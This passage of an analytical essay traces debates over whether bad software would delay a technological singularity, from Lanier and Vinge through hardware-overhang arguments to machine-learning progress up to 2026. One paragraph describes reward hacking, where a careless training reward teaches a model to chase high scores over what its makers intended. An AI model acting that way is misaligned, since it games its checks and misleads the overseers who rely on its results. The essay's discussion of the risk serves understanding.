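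That is more responsibility than Lanier's charge implies, but only if Vinge is right about the competition. Someone who wrongly believes that a technology is unstoppable will give up a choice that was still open, as MacKenzie thought the opponents of accurate missiles had done. The belief also spreads easily among competitors, because a competitor who is convinced that the others will go ahead gives them reason to fear that it will too. In this situation, Lanier's self-fulfilling prophecy and Vinge's competition are parts of the same process.

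### Whether the forecasters believed in inevitability

Lanier attributed a doctrine of predestination to people who disagreed about how much was certain. Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity," called it "inevitable" in 1993 only on the condition that it was possible at all, and he took the possibility of failure seriously. In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, he said the most likely outcome was a very sudden singularity arising from many small computers distributed throughout the world. The second most likely was no singularity, "because we never figure out how to get beyond software engineering" and fail to manage complexity. Lanier made the same point his main objection in his essay two years later.

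Moravec's language came closer to what Lanier described. In his 1998 article on computer hardware, he compared the growing abilities of computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and the most difficult human skills on the peaks. "At the present rate", he wrote, the water would cover the peaks within another half century, and he proposed that people build arks. In this picture, nobody causes the flood or can stop it. But his forecast depended on the rate continuing, and in *Robot* he thought taxes on robot industries might let people live in comfort, which assumes that governments would still have choices to make.

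Kurzweil denied the charge, writing that the story of the twenty-first century had not been written and that no particular story was inevitable. He claimed only that evolution, in which he included technology, would continue at its exponential pace. This concession is smaller than it sounds, because if the pace is fixed, people can influence what machines do but not how soon they arrive, and a society that wanted more time to prepare could not have it. He also thought the process was good on balance and called it "a spiritual direction", so he had little reason to want it slower.

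Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lanier did not name, offers the clearest contrast with Lanier's portrait. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to turn the expectation of a singularity into a movement. According to the Alignment Forum, Mark Plus had coined the word "singularitarian", and Yudkowsky asked for permission to take it over. The word had originally meant anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. In his April 2001 revision, Yudkowsky reserved it for people who act to make one more likely. He wrote that his programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, was not speculation and that he intended to spend his life making it real.

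This call to action makes sense only if the result depends on what people do. Yudkowsky explicitly called the singularity a natural event, meaning one that happens because people make it happen, and contrasted this with destiny, which would come whatever they did. He welcomed Singularitarians who considered it humanity's inevitable destiny on moral grounds, but preferred them to keep quiet about that belief. He felt responsible for ending poverty, disease and death, rather than relieved of responsibility.

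He nevertheless thought that if humanity survived long enough, somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, whatever safeguards were in place. "We cannot avoid the issue", he wrote, and people could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because it might at least have a conscience. He also opposed bans on dangerous technologies because he expected them to leave development to terrorists and rogue states, and he compared such bans to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He thought delay would gain nothing, and people would die of old age in the meantime.

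Lanier's charge fits this part of the argument much better than it fits Yudkowsky's attitude to his own work. Yudkowsky accepted a great deal of responsibility for how the machine would turn out, but he treated the decision to build it as already settled. He wrote that if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal all of humanity could share, though a far less attractive one than survival. People who did not share that goal had no way to decline, because on his reasoning their refusal would only change who built the machine.

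## The software argument restated and turned around, 2003 to 2012

In 2000 Lanier complained that software was brittle, but he didn't explain why or suggest a remedy. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, tried to do both. He thought the problem had got worse, with giant projects costing more, falling further behind schedule and failing more often. He called this trend "a macabre parody of Moore's Law" but gave no figures for it.

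### Programs that recognise one another

Lanier blamed the founders of computer science for picturing information as signals sent down a wire. A receiver can measure only one point on a wire at a time, so the meaning of each signal depends on when it arrives. Sender and receiver must therefore agree in advance on a protocol, exact rules about what comes in which order. Lanier argued that the parts of a single program communicate in the same way, like a vast tangle of telegraph wires.

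Suppose one program sends another a customer's name, street, city and postcode, in that order. If a programmer adds a telephone number after the name but forgets to update the receiving program, that program will read the number as the street, the street as the city and the city as the postcode. One small change has spoiled almost the whole record. A person reading the same list would cope easily, because people can recognize a telephone number in any position.

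Lanier wanted the parts of a program to read each other more as a person would. His model was the retina, which takes in many points of light at once, so that each point helps to make sense of the others. A program built this way guesses what it is looking at, predicts what will come next and uses its mistakes to guess better. It makes small errors constantly but should seldom fail completely. Lanier called the approach "phenotropic", meaning roughly the interaction of surfaces. Each module of a giant program would be small enough for programmers to write reliably by ordinary methods, and would have a user interface that either a person or another module could operate. In Discover's *Jaron's World*, he compared the modules to regions of the brain, which find and adapt to one another as the fetus develops.

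The proposal fits Parnas's explanation that programs are brittle because they jump between states instead of changing smoothly. A slightly altered face still resembles the original, so a program that works by resemblance regains some of that smoothness.

Lanier's best evidence was a face tracker that he and several colleagues had used to animate a computer-drawn head. It broke a camera image into a list of small local features and compared that list with the lists for known faces. He reported that the tracker worked very well. But faces vary smoothly, and its success does not show that an accounting program could recognise a payroll program in the same way.

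Guessing also has drawbacks. If each connection guesses correctly 999 times in 1,000, a task that passes through 1,000 of them will go right only 37 per cent of the time unless something corrects the errors. Lanier relied on feedback to correct them, as it does in animals. For some jobs, though, a wrong guess is worse than a crash. A bank would rather have a payment fail than reach a stranger with a similar name. Lanier called his idea speculative, and said it would take years to find out whether it worked in gigantic programs. Fifteen years later, Lewis (2018) reviewed the work it had inspired and was still considering how further research might reach Lanier's goal.

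Kurzweil had recommended something similar in 2001, when he proposed avoiding brittle code by using self-organising systems that learn patterns. If protocols cause brittleness, it results from a choice programmers made in the mid-twentieth century, and programmers could choose differently. If Lanier's remedy worked, it would therefore remove his own main reason for doubting the forecasts.

### Whether genes are brittle too

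In a January 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Lanier wrote that if software stayed brittle, there would be "a huge dampening effect" on the digital elite's plans for a very fast takeoff. He contrasted software with living things, in which he thought a small change in the genes usually makes a small change in the body.

Eric Raymond, a programmer who helped shape the open-source movement, objected that genes are brittle too. Besides citing the fruit-fly mutations mentioned earlier, he argued in Cato Unbound that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes that can fail. He said people overlook the biological failures because most of the victims die in the womb. He also accused Lanier of mistaking the faults of Microsoft Windows for faults of software in general. Users of Linux and Apple's Macintosh had much less trouble, which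 Raymond took as proof that robust software was only a hard engineering problem.

Lanier replied in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* that the number of deadly mutations did not matter as long as there were also many survivable ones that resembled each other. Adaptation by trial and error requires small changes to have small effects fairly often, or it cannot separate slight improvements from slight mistakes. Lanier described this as a signal-to-noise ratio, and argued that living things have enough signal but software does not, because small changes to a program too often have large effects.

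Lanier had the stronger argument in this exchange. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many single-letter changes leave the protein unchanged. Natural selection can work with mutations like these even if others are fatal. But this mostly counts against the hope that software would evolve by itself. Programmers do not change code at random. They usually have some idea of what a line does, and they can undo a fatal change in seconds.

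Lanier now thought that repairing digital systems might take centuries. His evidence was largely anecdotal. Two founders of computer science departments had just lost half an hour trying to read email from a university account, and an Apple update had disrupted his own music software. Such stories show that software wasted people's time in 2006, but they are weak evidence that repairs might take centuries. He added that he was delighted by people who believed in the Messiah, or in an emergent mind of the internet, so long as they did not expect either soon. He thought people who expected such things in their own lifetimes tended to become "nutty, extremist", and he counted some believers in the singularity among them.

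### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, considered what the world would be like if Lanier turned out to be right. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, but he believed a good planner should consider alternatives. He thought one plausible reason it might not happen was that people "never figure out how to 'do the software'".

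In 1998 Vinge had ranked this as the second most likely outcome. He now described its signs. Projects meant to exploit faster computers would fail more and more spectacularly, until their owners abandoned them regardless of how much they had already spent. Attempts at complete automation would go especially badly. He noted that human controllers occasionally direct one aircraft into another, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at the same moment.

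Customers would then lose interest in faster computers that nobody could use properly, and manufacturers would slow down, so Moore's law would fail even if physics allowed it to continue. Vinge expected data storage to stagnate last because its structure is simple and regular. People would end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that could make good use of the data. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

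Lanier had missed this link between software and hardware. His "planet of helpdesks" required hardware to keep improving for decades while software stood still, and he did not ask who would keep paying for the improvements. Vinge's answer is not certain either, since people might buy faster chips for films and games alone. But if Vinge was right, bad software would eventually stop hardware from improving too.

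Vinge did not expect people to be safe without the singularity. In one of his three longer-term scenarios, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and ends in war. In another, the "Golden Age", the population gently declines and everyone becomes prosperous. He found that scenario less plausible than the third, the "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and much cheaper rockets to make them possible. Even if poor software protected humanity from superintelligent machines, as Lanier had suggested, people would still have their existing weapons.

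### The complexity brake

In an October 2011 article for Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, giving a different reason for expecting the software to come late. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that people would need to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect any of these to produce human-level software in time.

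Allen and Greaves's main argument was about the brain. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step becomes harder. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". In a passage that Kling reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. Frederick Brooks had similarly said that nearly all the parts of a large program are different. Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would not avoid the difficulty. In a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

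Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen had parodied, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He argued again that the genome contains far too little information to specify a separate design for every brain circuit, so the brain must reuse a limited number of designs. Scientists would need to understand those designs, he said, but not every connection.

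This is a good answer to the claim that every structure in the brain is different. It answers the complexity brake less well, because a short description can still be very hard to understand. Biologists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003 but could not work out from it how a brain thinks.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that nobody has to understand the brain, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. A sufficiently faithful copy would work even if its makers could not explain it. But someone has to decide which features of a brain to record, and the bird comparison suggests how they might get this wrong.

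Allen and Greaves made one exception, for a rare and unexpected insight that might change the course of research and release the brake. If such an insight came after several more decades of hardware progress, the people who had it would own far more computing power than they needed. Two researchers had examined that scenario a year earlier.

### Late software on abundant hardware

Anders Sandberg, who had called Lanier's software argument flawed in 2000, was working at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by 2010. That October, he and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence spoke at a philosophy conference in Munich. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from an argument they found in Moravec, Vinge and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. According to this argument, hardware more powerful than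 a brain will become cheap within a few decades, and programmers will probably produce the software within two decades after that, so human-level artificial intelligence will probably exist before 2060.

The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, citing Lanier's 2000 essay as an example. He conceded that although faster computers had helped with chess, vision and text, better algorithms had often brought larger gains. He added that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not increased nearly as much.

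Sandberg suggested that the research had to proceed in sequence, because it needed rare insights and because researchers had to see the results of one experiment before they could plan the next. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand working for ten. If so, progress would be slow, irregular and hard to predict, much as Lanier had said of science in general.

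Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much hardware would be available when somebody built the first human-level machine. If hardware had been the obstacle, the machine would appear as soon as the richest project could afford to run it. That project would have little computing power to spare, and the number of such machines could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If software had been the obstacle, hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, so the project could immediately run many copies of the machine, or a faster or larger version.

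This surplus is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time their software exists. The term has since become vague. The post *taboo compute overhang*, on the forum LessWrong, describes asking some friends what it meant and getting several different answers.

A simple example shows how the surplus grows. Suppose that in some starting year $1 billion buys just enough hardware to run one human-level program at human speed, and that a dollar buys twice as much computing power every eighteen months. A project with a fixed budget of $1 billion would then be in the following position when the software arrived:

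| Delay in the software | Copies the project can run at once | Price of hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $1 billion |
| 7.5 years | 32 | about $31 million |
| 15 years | 1,024 | about $1 million |
| 30 years | about 1 million | about $1,000 |

A project that had the software from the start would also be able to run 1,024 copies after fifteen years. But it would have run two copies after eighteen months and four after three years, while everyone else watched and prepared. In this example the delay removes the years in which there are only a few copies, without increasing the number at any date.

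Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle singularity that at first speeds up no faster than hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it would be hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. The sharp version worried him because most societies would be unprepared after decades of disappointment, there would be little time to make the machines safe, and the first project to succeed would gain so much that it might neglect safety to win.

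The falling price in the last column adds another danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 essay, argues that an overhang would let many more organisations build a superintelligent machine, perhaps including small teams with little money. Joy had feared this about technologies that depend mainly on knowledge.

### How much the surplus would speed things up

Sandberg's explanation of why software progress is slow weakens the rest of his argument. If ten thousand people cannot do ten years' research in one year, a thousand copies of a program may not be able to either, because they too would have to wait for insights and experimental results.

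Salamon (2011), a colleague of Shulman's, suggested a partial solution. A program can use surplus hardware to run faster as well as to run more copies of itself, and running faster speeds up even the steps that must be done in sequence. This depends on the kind of hardware. Since about 2005, chip makers had gained most of their extra power by adding parallel processors, which favours copies over speed.

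Faster thinking would not shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. If a share *s* of a research project consists of such waiting, and the researchers do everything else *N* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

With the 1,024-fold surplus from a fifteen-year delay, the project goes about 91 times as fast if waiting took up 1 per cent of the original time, about 10 times as fast if it took up 10 per cent, and only twice as fast if it took up half. Even a tenfold gain would fit ten years of research into one, so the overhang could still matter a great deal, but it might produce a much smaller jump than the number of copies suggests.

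The experiments also use computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, clever researchers can largely work around a shortage of computing power, and improvements in software alone could plausibly keep accelerating. If *σ* is below 1, the shortage limits overall progress, which would keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion. A project with a large overhang would have plenty of computing power at first, but the processors it used to run more copies would not be available for experiments.

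### When bad software protects people

Lanier had called the maddening faults of computers "the best insurance our species has". Shulman and Sandberg accepted much of his premise but came close to the opposite conclusion. If software is the bottleneck, each further year of bad software makes its eventual success more abrupt, as surplus hardware builds up. Sandberg therefore considered trying to remove the software limits early, though he supposed somebody would already have done so if it were easy. He also considered speeding up research on scanning and simulating human brains, hoping for a gentler transition limited by hardware. He saw that this could also fail, because surplus hardware would build up for simulated brains if neuroscience became the bottleneck. Slowing Moore's law would shrink the surplus directly, but he doubted anyone would want to.

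Bad software, Lanier's insurance against the Singularity, protects people fully only if nobody ever writes good software, and he did not claim that in the essay. If good software is merely late, the delay helps people who use the time to prepare. Sandberg thought people would have little reason to prepare, because few maintain expensive safeguards against something that seems unlikely. Lanier's reassurance could make this worse by giving people who believe it even less reason to prepare.

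The opposing argument depends on hardware continuing to improve while the software is stuck. In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, hardware stops improving because customers stop paying for better machines. The surplus would then stay small, and the singularity could be late and smooth. Physical limits would have a similar effect. If hardware stopped improving after fifteen years in the example above, the project could run 1,024 copies whether the software came then or a century later, and the longer wait would only give people more time.

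The first successful program must also be reasonably efficient. Lanier and Wirth had both complained that programs waste whatever computing power they get. If the first human-level program used a thousand times as much computing power as it needed, it would use up the whole surplus from a fifteen-year delay. But waste of this kind can disappear quickly. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, cites a 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers, which described a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. Few other kinds of problem had seen such large gains. Still, a machine that could find similar savings in its own code would recover the surplus that its first version had used up.

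Finally, Shulman and Sandberg's sharp transition requires the software to arrive more or less all at once. A single missing insight might turn decades of failure into success within months. If programs improve gradually, companies will use each improvement on the hardware they already have, and the public will see increasingly able machines for years before one matches a person. Kurzweil's account of speech recognition describes this kind of gradual progress.

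## How the software argument stands after machine learning, 2012 to 2026

After 2012, some kinds of software improved dramatically, over many releases instead of in one leap. The programs that improved most were those that engineers trained on examples instead of writing line by line, as Kurzweil had recommended in 2001. This approach avoids some of the faults Lanier complained about and introduces others.

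### Programs that people train

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Given five guesses per picture from a thousand categories, it missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

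In an ordinary program, a person has chosen every instruction. The people who build a network write a fairly short program that mostly multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. AlexNet had 60 million of them. Training starts with random weights. The program measures how wrong the network's answer to an example is, a quantity called the loss, *L*. It then works out whether raising each weight *w* slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

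new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, although nobody has written a description of a cat into the program.

The method works because a slight change in a weight usually changes the output only slightly. Parnas had blamed the brittleness of ordinary programs on the lack of this property, and in 2006 Lanier had called it essential for adaptation by trial and error. The same property makes a network tolerant of damage. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet's connections from 61 million to 6.7 million and retrained the rest, without losing accuracy. An operating system that lost nine-tenths of its code could not be repaired this way. Trained networks are statistical programs, unlike the software that, Lanier had complained, "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics".

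But a smooth response can still be steep. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a change too faint for a person to see could make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence. They attributed this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 150,000 inputs, about as many numbers as there are in a small colour photograph, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If random noise shifts every input up or down by 0.007, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.03. If each shift instead matches the sign of its weight, the total moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. That is almost 400 times the effect of the noise, with each input shifted by the same amount.

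The training goal is another weakness. After a language model learns to predict text, developers now train it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs thousands of these training tasks. A careless reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its makers intended. As with the brittleness Lanier described in 2000, a small mistake has a large effect, but it can be harder to notice because the program keeps running.

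### Whether deep learning was the "unforeseen" achievement

Lanier conceded that "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements" might rescue software. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is the obvious candidate, but its central ideas were not new. Frank Rosenblatt had built a simple trainable network in the 1950s, and the training method described above became widely known in 1986. Kurzweil listed neural networks first among his methods. Lanier described colleagues who expected a neural network to grow with Moore's law until it could rewrite its own operating system.

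Few people foresaw how well the old idea would work with far more data and computing power. Its success supports the belief Lanier was attacking, that faster hardware would make software better as well as quicker. It also fits Moravec's claim that a shortage of computing power had held artificial intelligence back. New ideas mattered too, including the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a network relate each word in a passage to the others, and it made today's language models practical. Lanier's proviso covers the transformer better than it covers deep learning as a whole. But because the proviso could cover any later discovery, it also makes his forecast very hard to refute.

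Kurzweil chose the right family of methods but was wrong about where the design would come from. He wrote that the brain "is not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions, each organised differently, and he expected engineers to model them one after another. Language models are much closer to one big neural net. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, stacked 96 layers of nearly the same design. Brain research moved far more slowly. In October 2024 a consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Kurzweil made a better guess with the other route in his 1999 book, training large networks to read and then giving them the world's literature.

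Lanier's suggestion that a layer of software that can change fast cannot change much has held up less well. A neural network's weights form a layer that can change fast, running on layers that change slowly, usually including the Linux system he disliked. The same basic design can learn to translate, write programs or prove theorems, depending on its training. By 2026 such networks were writing operating-system code as well as applets. They had not replaced the slow layers, so Lanier was right that old foundations persist, but those foundations limited what people could build on them much less than he expected.

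One complaint in Lanier's essay has aged better. He wrote that artificial intelligence had become "more of a craft than a branch of science or engineering", and that many practitioners had stopped caring how their creations worked. Craft was enough to produce very capable machines, but researchers still cannot read a large network's weights as they would read a program, so its odd failures are hard to predict.

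### Kurzweil's dates

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020. He expected the software to follow around 2030.

A graphics card is a fair test of the first. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080 went on sale in September 2020 for $699. It could perform about 30 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or up to 119 trillion of the less precise operations that neural networks can often use. At that price, $1,000 bought about 43 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or up to 170 trillion less precise ones. Whether this was enough depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 1,000 trillion operations a second would more likely than not be enough.

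| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations per second | Using 32-bit operations | Using less precise operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | 2.3 times too slow | 1.7 times faster than needed |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1,000 trillion | 23 times too slow | 6 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20,000 trillion | 465 times too slow | 118 times too slow |

Kurzweil therefore missed by his own standard, even though the table is generous to him in counting each of the card's operations as one of his "calculations" and leaving out the cost of the rest of the computer. Moravec, who had said only the 2020s, was about right. Kurzweil missed because he assumed that computing power per dollar would double every year from 1997, but the card of 2020 implies a doubling every sixteen to eighteen months. Over 23 years, that slower rate leaves computing power per dollar roughly 50 to 200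 times lower than he assumed. The growth was still real, and his prediction was good by the usual standards of technological forecasting.

Nobody can judge Kurzweil's second date, for human-level machine intelligence, until 2030. By the end of 2026 machines were well beyond most people in mathematics and programming but still made mistakes in tasks that children find easy. His date looks much better than it did in 2001, and better than Lanier's expectation that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the previous half-century of software was any guide. The detailed models of several hundred brain regions, which Kurzweil also expected within thirty years, are far from complete. The software may still arrive on time, although the hardware was late and the brain models hardly mattered, so his forecast could prove about right for the wrong reason.

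### Algorithms that improved faster than chips

In machine learning, software began to improve faster than hardware, reversing the lag that Lanier had called the "Great Shame" of computer science. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it took to train a network to AlexNet's level. The number of operations fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every sixteen months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. Because the two gains multiply, the cost of reaching the same result would have fallen by a factor of almost 500.

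That comparison covers one old task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a general rate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of operations *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

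The constant *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, reaching the same capability takes e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computing. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta built by the same recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. This means it halved roughly every five months.

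The figure is much less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues had only three families of models from which to estimate *k*, which gave annual gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times. Allowing for statistical error, the range ran from no gain to 50 times. The central estimate is still far above the rate at which Kurzweil thought programmers were improving, which was a doubling every six years, or 12 per cent a year. But that estimate is about how little computing a trained program needs, whereas Kurzweil's rate is about how much work a programmer gets done.

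Better methods also accounted for a good part of what the newest models could do. According to Ho and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

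Kaplan's best evidence came from three models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The first stage therefore cannot explain the gain, and Kaplan credited reinforcement learning. Which methods mattered most overall remains less clear. Anthropic had not published how much each technique contributed, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

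Software still depends on hardware. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Many improvements also help substantially only on large machines. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computation at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher with the computers of 2000 might have tried such a technique and reasonably abandoned it. Some software gains could not have appeared until better hardware was available, although Lanier treated hardware and software as runners in a race.

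### Faster algorithms and Lanier's scaling argument

Lanier's other technical argument was that the difficulty of many problems grows faster than the speed of chips. In 2026, AI systems found better algorithms for several famous problems, including some for which most experts had thought better algorithms were impossible.

The most dramatic case was 3-SAT, in which a solver must make *n* yes-or-no choices that together meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more choices. By 2019 computer scientists had a method whose running time grew roughly as 1.307^*n*, with which the same speedup adds about 52 choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method must multiply its work by some fixed factor for each extra choice. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it,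 as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so on very large problems a faster computer can handle more extra choices than it could under any fixed factor.

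Other results were just as surprising in theory but made almost no practical difference. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams presented proofs that an Anthropic model had produced and that they had simplified and strengthened. One proof concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The work had seemed to grow as *n*², where *n* is the length of the list, but it can grow as *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 per cent of the work, before counting any extra overhead. The new method would halve the work only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

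These discoveries do not change Lanier's laptop example. An indexing program still has to read every new file, and no algorithm that sorts by comparing items can sort *n* of them in fewer than roughly *n* × log₂ *n* steps. Lanier was right that the computation needed often grows faster than the size of the problem, and for a great many problems it still does. But several limits that had seemed inherent to computation existed only because no one had thought of a better method. Lanier had made his forecast depend on new ideas, and machines had now begun to produce them.

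### Who writes the code

Lanier had seen no evidence that people could write software capable of designing its own successors, but by 2026 there was some. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

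Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, with people supervising, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this on ratings by its own models, so the estimate is rough.

Outsiders have found the effect hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

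Reinforcement learning is a rival explanation for the recent speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that this was really a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If reinforcement learning explains the first change, it may also explain the second, with Anthropic adopting it later. On this view, AI-written code deserves less credit than its volume suggests.

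Elsewhere in the economy, AI increased coding much more than it increased software releases. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Frederick Brooks's division of programming into essential and accidental work suggests why. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the effort behind a release, AI makes that share 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

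1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c*/2.8).

For this to equal 1.3, *c* must be about 36 per cent. Even if coding took no time, releases would then rise by only about 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it. The calculation is only illustrative, since it uses the largest effect, 180 per cent, and developers may also have put more into each release. But it fits Lanier's complaint, which was about how well software served people rather than how fast programmers could produce it.

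AI has done more to weaken his argument about legacy code. Programmers often keep an old program because nobody understands it well enough to replace it, and sometimes the source code has been lost. Hobbyists who wanted to preserve or adapt old video games faced an extreme version of this problem. They had only the machine instructions of the finished game, and teams of volunteers spent years reconstructing source code that would produce them. By October 2026 AI was doing this work so fast that decomp.dev, a site where the hobbyists tracked their progress, announced it was closing, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

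Games suit the method because a computer can check the result against the original, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explained. The new source code is correct if it produces exactly the same machine instructions. A bank replacing its payment system has a harder task because the new program must behave differently in some ways and identically in all others, and the bank may have no complete list of either. Old code is now much easier to read and rewrite, so lock-in is weaker where the difficulty was understanding the code, but it remains strong where thousands of other systems depend on the old behaviour.

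### Where software still breaks

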